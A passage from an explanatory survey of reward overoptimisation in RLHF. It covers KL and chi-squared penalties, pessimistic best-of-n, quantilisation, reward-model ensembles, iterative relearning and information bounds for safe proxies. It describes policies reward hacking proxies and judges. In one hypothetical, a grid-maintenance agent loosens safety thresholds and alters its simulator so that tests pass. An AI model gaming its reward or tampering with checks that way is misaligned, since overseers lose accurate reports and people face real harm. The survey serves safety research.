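| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

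Without a penalty, the true reward fell far below the base policy's in every environment. The KL penalty on actions prevented this, but brought no real improvement in the glucose control or pandemic environments. In glucose control, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

Most of that benefit came from comparing occupancy measures, not from the choice of divergence. A KL penalty on occupancy measures reached −48.9 in glucose control, almost as good as chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result, −10.24. Chi-squared had a clear advantage only in the tomato grid.

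The language-model test compares only the divergences, because actions and occupancy measures coincide there. The difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is about half the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models. The chi-squared runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on the gold score, because they found that a policy could hack the gold model too.

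### Competing with any policy the data cover

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use the same chi-squared divergence to learn directly from recorded choices in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In DPO, the proxy is τ ln[π/π₀]. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, adds the ratio to get τ(π/π₀ + ln[π/π₀]). This changes one line of code and combines a chi-squared penalty with the KL penalty. If rewards span a range of 1 and τ is 0.1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under π₀. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to roughly 11 times.

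This divergence suits the problem because it bounds the proxy's error. If the proxy's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs is ε², its average error on another policy's outputs is at most √((1 + χ²) ε²), apart from a constant factor when the proxy comes from comparisons. In the medical example, ε² is 0.064, so the bound is 0.8 for the policy that always gives B and 8 for the one that always gives C, which is exactly the actual error for C. A penalty on χ² is therefore largest where the proxy could be most wrong, which makes the method pessimistic without requiring an error margin for each response.

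As a result, the policy's regret against any comparison policy is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where n is the number of comparisons and χ² is the comparison policy's divergence. As with the earlier pessimistic methods, the data have to cover only the policy that developers hope to match, whereas plain DPO needs data covering every policy that training might find. Under this bound, competing with a policy that always gives B takes about a hundredth as many comparisons as competing with one that always gives C.

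The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the ideal penalised policy, and the proxy rewards it implies stay within a known range. The limit includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, so it may be too loose to give a useful number for realistic ranges. Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences can be circular.

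Their illustration has four responses and n comparisons. With n = 100, the starting policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a useless response otherwise. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other two responses are worth 0. The developers know all this except which rare response is worth 1. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison, and then the fitted reward may favour the wrong one.

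Suppose the proxy reward overrates a rare response that is actually worthless. With β = 0.11, a KL penalty leads to a policy that gives this response about half the time, and its regret against always giving the safe response is 0.25. The best coefficient, about 0.22, reduces the regret to 0.08. A chi-squared penalty on the same wrong reward can reduce the regret to 0.01. In a more elaborate version of this example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO does badly with every coefficient.

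They also trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare the summaries with a baseline. The figures show how often the model's summary won, averaged over three runs.

| KL coefficient τ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
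| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The same coefficient restrains the chi-squared method more than DPO, because the chi-squared method adds a second penalty to DPO's. The rows with τ = 0.005 therefore compare a fairly cautious policy with a nearly unrestrained one. When each method uses its best settings, the difference is within the margin of error. Poor settings do less damage to the chi-squared method, though it also got worse with four passes at τ = 0.05.

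### Selection that does not get worse with more draws

In best-of-n, n determines both the chance of drawing a good response and the strength of optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that separates the two. It draws N responses and finds the cut-off m at which the average of (r̂ − m)/λ, with negative values counted as zero, equals 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its own value of this quantity, and returns the first one it accepts.

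With enough draws, this reproduces the policy that maximises Ĵ − (λ/2)χ². In the medical example with λ = 0.103, the cut-off is 0, and the method makes no response more than 39 times as likely as before. The true reward approaches 0.806 and stays there as N grows, whereas under best-of-n it reaches a similar peak and then falls.

Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that the regret of best-of-n can grow in proportion to √n times the proxy's typical error, ε. At the best n, the upper bound on its regret shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the bound for the pessimistic method shrinks as ε, the fastest rate any selection method can achieve. If ε became 1,000 times smaller, the bound would become about 100 times smaller for best-of-n and 1,000 times smaller for the pessimistic method. With the pessimistic method, true reward can still decline as the number of samples grows if it starts above the level the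 bound guarantees, but it cannot fall below that level.

These guarantees use the coverage measure 1 + χ², which averages over the comparison policy's outputs. If the starting policy also meets a stricter coverage condition, that no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the starting policy, then best-of-n with a well-chosen n is also nearly optimal.

The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions, four reward models, and up to 8,192 draws per question. With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy on these questions by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic method by 12.0% and 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison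 also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best λ for it but did not tune n. They suspect the results were close because each answer was either right or wrong, which makes the two senses of coverage coincide.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Quantilisation caps the increase in probability directly. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the starting policy's options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their starting probabilities, instead of seeking the highest-scoring option.

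Restricting the starting policy to a fraction q of its probability makes each remaining response exactly 1/q times as likely, and all others impossible. (If the boundary falls within one response, the policy keeps only part of that response's probability.) So π(y|x) ≤ π₀(y|x)/q for every response. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a response does. Then

Σ π(y|x) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y|x) c(y).

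The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the starting policy. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is, and it covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of.

In the medical example, the top tenth of the starting policy consists of exactly B and C. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 gives B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, so its true reward is 0.95. The expected harm from C rises from 0.004 to 0.04, the most the bound allows. With q = 0.01, C makes up 10% of the responses and the true reward drops to 0.5. With q = 0.001, the quantiliser always gives C.

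Best-of-10 satisfies the same bound, since it never makes a response more than ten times as likely. But it still gives the useless A 35% of the time, and the policy's true reward is 0.60. A quantiliser has the highest proxy score of all policies that satisfy the bound for every possible cost. Such policies cannot make any response more than 1/q times as likely, because all the cost might come from that response. The quantiliser gives the top-scoring responses as much probability as this limit allows.

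The bound depends on how safe the starting policy is. If the starting policy causes a disaster in one case in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 may do so in one case in a thousand. The bound also weakens quickly if an agent quantilises each action separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. To keep the original guarantee, the agent would have to sample and rank complete plans, which is much harder when the environment is unpredictable.

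### Disagreement between several proxies

All the restraints so far use distance from the starting policy as a sign that the proxy may be wrong. Disagreement between reward models is another sign, because if several models score a response very differently, at least some of them must be wrong about it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score C at 4, 5, −1, 3 and 4, and all of them score B at 1. C's average is 3, so C still beats B. C's lowest score is −1, so B wins under the second method. B also wins under the third if half the variance is subtracted, because C's variance is 4.4 and its score falls to 0.8.

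The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. The researchers repeated the tests with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 draws, taking the lowest score from the reward models or subtracting the variance of their scores prevented any visible overoptimisation. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging alone still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

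Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and this lowered the final gold score considerably. Larger reward models and more data improved the results further, so an ensemble can add to the gains from both. Ensembles helped even when the proxies were almost as large as the policy.

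Taking the lowest score is safe if, for every response, at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. That condition is hard to meet with models as similar as these five, which had the same pretraining and the same comparisons, and differed only in the initial values of their last layer and the order of the data. If all five score C between 3 and 5, for instance because the comparisons made confident answers look good, the lowest score is still 3 and C wins. Eisenstein and colleagues studied such shared errors in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023).

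Coste and colleagues' gold model could hide this problem. Their label noise was random, so different models could make different mistakes. But if human labellers all share a bias towards confident answers, every model trained on their choices will probably learn it.

Combining models of different origins reduces this risk. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image generators against one proxy and used two unrelated reward models only as a check. When the proxy measured how well software could read the text in a picture, ordinary training produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds. Their method takes the share of other images in the batch that an image outscores on the proxy, and subtracts the average share it outscores on the other two models. A large difference suggests that the proxy score is too high. The method applies the KL penalty only to the images with the largest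 differences, and penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. Without a penalty on the rest, the policy could move away from its starting point more freely, so training did not slow down as it does when every image is penalised.

### Avoiding sharp peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training towards regions where the proxy is more likely to be accurate. They assume that very similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the proxy score changes abruptly between two such responses, the proxy must be wrong about at least one. For example, an automatic judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of one formatting detail.

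Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy scores differ by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the higher-scoring response at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts 98%. The more often a policy produces pairs like this, the less accurate the proxy is on that policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues use this relationship to derive a lower bound on the proxy's prediction error.

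To avoid such sharp peaks, they subtract a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, and maximise

Ĵ(π) − γ ‖∇Ĵ(π)‖²,

where the gradient shows how the average proxy score responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Optimisation then favours broad, flat maxima. Computing the effect of the extra term exactly would be expensive, so the training program takes a small trial step along the gradient, measures the gradient again, and uses the difference.

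In one experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics and judged by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had access to the correct answers. Without the extra term, the gradient grew sharply just as the model began to exploit the judge's errors, and the true reward collapsed. Adding the term prevented the collapse, and the true reward ended higher. The method also outperformed a KL penalty in tests where the proxy was a learned reward model or a set of fixed rules for mathematics answers. With the fixed rules, it kept the model from concentrating on the required format at the expense of the answer.

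The theory does not closely match these experiments. It assumes that actions are continuous quantities with normally distributed noise, and it requires a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method might not prevent a policy from settling in a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. In the earlier example of answer length, the proxy never changed abruptly but was still badly wrong about very long answers.

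### What each restraint must know in advance

Someone has to set the strength of each of these restraints. The chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues requires only the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, which developers can estimate by having people rate ordinary outputs. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

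But the estimate can miss the errors that matter. If experts in the medical example rated 1,000 of the starting policy's responses, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was C. The estimated correlation would then be 1, the formula for λ would give 0, and training without a penalty would produce a policy that always gives C. Developers would need a larger penalty than the formula gives, but they couldn't work out how much larger from the ratings. Pessimistic selection has a similar problem, because the best λ depends on the proxy's average squared error, all of which comes from C.

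Quantilisation requires no information about the proxy's errors. Developers only need to know how much harm the starting policy does on average and how large a multiple of that harm they can accept. The average harm is easier to estimate for a chatbot with a long record of use than for an agent in a new role, where the worst outcomes may never have occurred. Because quantilisation ignores where the proxy is wrong, it can be too cautious. It limits every response to the same multiple of its probability under the starting policy, even a response that developers know to be good.

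Ensembles and gradient regularisation can in principle detect errors without reference to the starting policy, but an ensemble needs at least one member that does not share the error, and gradient regularisation needs the error to be abrupt. Developers cannot confirm either condition from the proxy scores alone. Because the conditions differ, it makes sense to combine restraints, as Coste and colleagues did with an ensemble and a small KL penalty.

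The published comparisons also make choosing settings look easier than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, Huang and colleagues (2025) picked the best λ, and Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient with the best final gold score. All of them could measure the true reward as often as they liked. Developers of a real system would have to choose settings using a limited number of human judgements, which would need to cover outputs from the optimised policy.

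## Learning a new proxy between rounds of optimisation

Human judgements of the optimised policy's outputs can also train a better proxy. Developers sample responses from the latest policy, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model and optimise again, for as many rounds as their budget allows. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 typically ran this loop about once a week. Meta's Llama 2 team began with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected another 1.4 million during the rounds.

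### How fresh comparisons repair an error

In the medical example, optimising with a KL coefficient of β = 0.5 produced a policy that gives C 65% of the time and has a true reward of −2.43. Suppose developers draw 1,000 pairs of responses from this policy. About 457 of these pairs compare C with A or B, whereas only about 2 in 1,000 pairs from the starting policy do. If people choose according to the true rewards, C loses at least 98% of these comparisons, and the refitted proxy scores it at −4, give or take about 0.4. Optimising the starting policy against this proxy with the same β gives B 45% of the time and almost never C, so the true reward is 0.45.

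The developers would have learned less if they had optimised more strongly in the first round. At β = 0.1 the policy gives C almost every time, so nearly every pair would be two copies of C. Drawing one response in each pair from the starting policy solves this, because 999 pairs in 1,000 then compare C with a different response. Xiong and colleagues use this method when the existing data are diverse. They report that Claude's developers paired models from different stages of training, and that Llama 2's developers also varied how randomly the model sampled.

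The new proxy can still contain errors about responses that the policy has rarely or never given. Suppose the starting policy gives a fourth response, D, once in a million times, and D has a true reward of −4 but a proxy score of 3. In the first round, at β = 0.5, D's probability rises only to about 1 in 11,000, so the 1,000 pairs probably do not include it. If correcting C's score encourages the developers to lower β to 0.1 in the second round, the new policy gives D more than 99.9% of the time. A third round can correct D's score, but only after training has produced a policy that gives D. People therefore need to label each policy's outputs before its release, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds will be needed.

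### What to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the main design choices using a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained a policy of 410 million parameters, mostly against proxies of 70 million, for four rounds, each with 1,000 new comparisons and 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so policies could move more than 200 nats from the starting policy.

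In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. When every round restarted from the original model, later rounds avoided this collapse, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. The gains levelled off after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design.

The first choice is whether to keep old comparisons. Discarding them can bring back an error that an earlier round fixed. Once the policy has stopped giving C, new comparisons contain no evidence about it, so a proxy fitted only to them could again score C at 4. Wolf and colleagues compared keeping all comparisons, keeping only the latest, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

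Part of that advantage must come from having more data, since by the fourth round the proxy had four times as many comparisons to learn from. But the other two methods did far better in the fourth round than in the first while using no more data. Comparisons of the optimised policy's outputs were therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting policy's outputs.

Developers can also combine the proxies themselves. In the medical example, the first proxy scores C at 4 and the second at −4, so their average is 0 and still contains half the error. Taking the lower score keeps the correction, but it also keeps any score that an earlier proxy set too low. With the smallest proxies, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the models' parameters clearly improved on using the latest proxy alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the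 lowest both came close to the results of keeping all the data.

Where each round's training began made the largest difference. Restarting from the original model was the most robust. Continuing from the last policy did worst, because a policy that had overoptimised in one round had become less random, so it had less to learn from and could not recover in the next. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

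In the medical example, after optimisation at β = 0.1, the policy gives B about once in 100 billion samples. Even with a perfectly corrected proxy, policy-gradient training from this point would never sample B and so could not reinforce it.

Restarting also has a drawback, because each round discards the previous policy's improvements. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round with parameters partway between those at the start and end of the previous round. This version improved steadily and benefited from larger proxies, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. They suspect that with more rounds it might match restarting.

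They also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The distributions moved apart again at large divergences in every round, most quickly in the first. This measure can detect differences that don't show up in the average, but it doesn't compare the two scores for each response, so a proxy that gave every response some other response's gold score would look perfect.

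### Measuring divergence from the original or the last policy

When a round begins from the last policy, developers often measure the KL penalty from there as well. The optimal policy after k rounds is then

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^((r̂₁(x, y) + … + r̂_k(x, y))/β),

where r̂₁ to r̂_k are the successive proxies. The penalties do not add up, but the proxy scores do. If the proxy stays the same, four rounds at β = 2 produce exactly the policy that a single round at β = 0.5 would have produced.

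| Round | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original policy (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.21 | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 3.96 | −2.43 |

A cap of half a nat per round would have allowed all four steps, but it would not have kept the last policy within two nats of the original. The steps add up to 0.72 nats, while the last policy is 3.96 nats from the original. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

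Refitting the proxy helps, but less than one might expect. The formula is equivalent to optimising the average of all k proxies so far with a KL coefficient of β/k. In the second round, C's corrected score of −4 only cancels the 4 from the first round, so C's odds relative to A return to their starting value.

Xiong and colleagues measure divergence from the original model in every round. They point out that if the reference model changes between rounds, each step stays small but the estimated rewards come to dominate the final policy, as if there were no penalty for divergence.

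The argument for moving the reference is that the original model is usually not very good, so a penalty for diverging from it holds back real improvement. To avoid this, He and colleagues, whose image generators the previous section described, replace the reference with the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by. They trained a generator to draw between one and nine objects and then asked it for ten. It drew the right number 38% of the time, compared with 9% for a policy with a fixed reference and β = 0.04, and 28% for one without a penalty. Their method also restricts the penalty to suspicious images and rewards variety, so the moving reference may not account for all of the improvement.

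On a text-rendering task, the proxy score rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400. Meanwhile, four of five other measures of image quality fell slightly and the fifth did not change. These small declines are what one would expect if the policy kept drifting from the original model. Developers who update the reference model can still keep a frozen copy of the original and track the policy's total divergence from it.

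### Regret over many rounds

Theorists judge such a loop by its total regret over T rounds, where a round may be a single prompt. Recent results are much better than older ones, partly because they use a different definition of regret, which compares policies by the penalised objective, J(π) − β KL(π‖π₀), computed with the true reward. The policy that maximises this objective, the penalised optimum, has no regret even if another policy has a higher true reward.

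In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response. It fits a proxy to the rewards so far, then adds a bonus to responses about which the data provide little information. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, but optimism works in a loop because an overestimate leads the policy to try the response, and the next observation corrects it. The total regret grows in proportion to (1/β) ln T, multiplied by factors for the complexity of the set of candidate reward functions. Earlier analyses of such loops gave a bound proportional to √T.

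The improvement comes from the penalised objective, under which a policy's loss is β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For small errors in the proxy, this divergence grows with the square of the error, so halving the error quarters the loss. If the error after t rounds is 1/√t, a loss equal to the error adds up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, while a loss equal to its square adds up to about 9.8.

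Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain logarithmic regret from comparisons without an exploration bonus. Their method draws one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, refits the proxy, and treats it as correct. This works because the penalty preserves some exploration. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum changes each response's probability under the starting policy by at most a factor of e^(1/β) in either direction.

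The same factor, e^(1/β), multiplies the bound on regret. At β = 0.02, one of the best coefficients for InstructGPT, the factor exceeds 10²¹. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with six possible actions and β = 1, and their method did only slightly worse than methods with a bonus. The theory therefore provides little information about the weak penalties that developers prefer.

The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues is closer to practice because it collects comparisons in large batches. If the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than d and does not depend on the desired accuracy. Halving the permitted error instead quadruples the batch size. The theorem guarantees only that one of the policies produced along the way is good. The developers must find it with a validation set, which again requires some way to measure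 the true reward.

Low regret on the penalised objective can hide a large loss of true reward. With a perfect proxy and β = 1, the penalised optimum in the medical example gives B only 23% of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but its true reward is 0.77 below that of always giving B, in every round. In general,

ordinary regret ≤ penalised regret + β T KL(π*‖π₀),

where π* is the policy with the highest true reward. A smaller β reduces the last term but raises the bound on the first. With the bound of Zhao and colleagues, the best compromise shrinks β roughly as 1/√T, and the total again grows roughly as √T. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) likewise needs a separate step to convert the bound of Wu and colleagues into one on ordinary regret.

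### When the reward model is too simple

All three analyses assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Without this assumption, the loop can fail even if every label is correct. In the earlier answer-length example, the true reward peaked at 500 words. Suppose the proxy can only be a multiple of the length. Comparisons of answers of about 100 words give it a positive slope, and the policy learns to write 2,000 words. Comparisons at that length then give it a negative slope, and the policy learns to write almost nothing. If developers keep only the latest comparisons, this cycle can repeat forever.

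Wolf and colleagues discuss whether the loop converges to a stable proxy, meaning one that retraining would reproduce. A known theorem guarantees convergence under several conditions, including that a small change in the proxy causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward can have a very different optimal policy.

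Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied such failures in a simulation with ten-dimensional actions, a true reward with a single narrow peak, and a small neural network as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds with correct labels, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. Such failures were especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward, and enlarging it helped substantially.

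They attribute the failure to ordinary training treating the proxy as fixed, although the policy's outputs determine the next proxy. Their remedy changes the score to

r̂ − γ (r̂ − r) ‖∇r̂‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the correction and the gradient ∇r̂ shows how strongly one training step on the response would change its score. The policy then earns less for a response whose score the next refit would lower. In the simulation, this correction led the policy to the peak.

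The formula requires the true reward r, which was available in the simulation but is unknown to developers. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also estimate the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. In the simplest form, if refitting has just lowered C's score from 4 to 3, they assume the score is still too high and subtract a multiple of the difference.

They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another language model as the labeller. A judge then compared each version with standard training on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the version that consulted the labeller when scoring responses won 63% of comparisons, but it had more information than standard training, so the comparison is not quite fair. The version without extra information won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties,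 which is weak evidence of a small benefit. Neither result shows that standard training had collapsed in the language model.

If a reward model cannot be accurate everywhere, it can at least be accurate on the current policy's responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly refit the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. This method needs no new labels, and it performed significantly better than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot data. However, reweighting cannot correct C's score if C appears in none of the comparisons.

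### Wrong labels and labels from the model itself

Random mistakes by labellers are fairly harmless. If a quarter of all labels are reversed at random, people appear to choose A over C 74% of the time instead of 98%, and the refitted proxy scores C about 1 point below A instead of 4. The order is still right, and the narrower gap acts like a higher KL coefficient.

Mistakes that labellers share are much worse. If C's confidence persuades people to choose it over A 98% of the time, refitting gives C a score of 4 again, this time based on hundreds of comparisons. Pessimistic methods would no longer penalise C, because the data now cover it well. Further rounds make the proxy a more accurate model of the labellers' mistake. Gauthier and colleagues' correction would not help either, since it relies on the labels to show which scores are too high. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o had a similar problem,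 because the new signal came from users who rewarded flattery.

Some developers use a model to label responses. Xiong and colleagues mention "self-rewarding" training, in which the language model judges its own responses. They also report that using a fixed reward model to label new responses often works better than training on the original comparisons alone. One possible reason is that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same data, so its labels can improve the policy. However, these labels provide no information about the reward model's own errors.

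Suppose the proxy labels its own training data for the next round. If it draws each label at random according to its predicted probabilities, the best fit to the new data is the same proxy. C keeps its score of 4, and the extra rounds only add optimisation against the old error. It is worse if the proxy always labels the higher-scoring response the winner, because C then beats A in 100% of comparisons instead of the predicted 98%, and each refit widens the gap between their scores.

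When the policy is its own judge, training the policy can also change the judge. The code-reasoning experiments described earlier, which ended in collapse, are only indirect evidence of this because they rewarded the model directly and did not refit a proxy between rounds. In the language-model test by Gauthier and colleagues, the labeller stayed frozen, so its mistakes could not grow with the policy's.

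A reward model's own predictions can still help reduce false confidence. Zhu and colleagues (2024) move each recorded label towards the model's current prediction after every pass through the data. In their example with three options, one pair is compared only once, and the model initially predicts 50% for it. Because the pair is so rare, training hardly changes this prediction, and the label moves towards 50% before a single surprising result can produce an infinite score. For pairs with many comparisons, the prediction quickly approaches the observed frequency and the labels follow it. The method therefore gives less weight to results from pairs with few comparisons, but it would leave C's score unchanged in the medical example, where the error came from extrapolation and there was no label to adjust.

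## Whether a fixed proxy can be safe under a very capable optimiser

Relearning lets people correct a proxy after the policy has exposed its errors. But a very capable agent might do irreversible harm in a single round of optimisation, before anyone could correct the proxy. It therefore matters whether developers could ever make a proxy good enough to optimise without limit and never revise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes suggests that an incomplete proxy is never good enough. Neth raises two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. In Neth's example, the true reward is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x alone, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is negative. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a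 true reward of 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each (worth 6) but slightly better than starting with 2 of each (worth 4). Second, the theorem's condition excludes every true reward that has a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for those rewards too.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that true rewards lie between −1 and 1. In this model, whether a fixed proxy is safe depends on how much information it contains about the true reward.

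### The premises

The reward depends only on the outcome, meaning a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent observes while it runs a company's software. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist. A designer can use one to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but the agent is then free to use extreme methods. Training an agent to imitate people instead involves rating the actions themselves.

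The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The proxy may come from code, human comparisons or written principles. The agent then learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Current systems only loosely fit this premise. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and this model does not explicitly maximise anything during use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it were maximising something.

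They also assume that most outcomes are worth little, and use a humanoid robot to explain why this makes competence dangerous. If an untrained neural network controls the robot's joints, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot maximises the output of an untrained network, it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The first robot follows an uninformed policy, and the second follows a well-informed policy for an uninformed reward. The first robot's true reward plays much the same role as the baseline value described earlier, and the second's plays much the same role as the orthogonal value. Catastrophe begins when true reward falls below a threshold V†, which lies somewhere between the two.

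The last premise is that every outcome has low attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. It is low for a complete course of events because so much depends on things the agent does not control.

In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this behaviour once someone had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

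### How much information a safe proxy needs

The mutual information I(r; r̂) is the number of bits about the true reward that the proxy contains. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least this long. Marklund and colleagues prove that if maximising the proxy achieves an expected true reward of at least V†, then

I(r; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†‖q).

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The uninformed level q is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half its standard deviation. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, in bits:

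KL(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

Their toy case illustrates both factors. Outcomes are either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability one in a million, independently of everything else. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable in a given environment. The agent then chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.

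The designer does not know which group the environment will pick, so the proxy has to work for all of them. An uninformed proxy puts a safe outcome at the top of 1% of the groups. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the designer has to raise this share to 50%, which costs

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits per group.

Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group does not help with the others, so the total is about 2.3 million bits. In this toy case q is 0.01; adding half the standard deviation, as the general theorem does, would lower the total to 1.1 million bits. Concentrating on half of the groups would not lower the total, because guaranteeing a safe outcome takes 6.6 bits per group, or 3.3 million bits for half a million groups.

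Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the plan needs for at least one to be attainable, and the KL factor reflects how hard each one is to find.

A random policy can still be quite safe in the toy case. Suppose 90% of policies are safe, but only 1% of attainable outcomes are. Because there are infinitely many of each, the first safe policy can lead to the first safe outcome, the second to the second, and so on without running out, and likewise for the unsafe ones. An agent that chose a policy at random would then reach a safe outcome with probability 0.9, while one that maximised an uninformed proxy would do so with probability 0.01.

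### Quantities that nobody has measured

The bound is proportional to 1/p but changes only slowly with q. With a threshold of 0.5, it gives the following amounts.

| Uninformed level q | Greatest attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | One in a thousand | 2,300 bits |
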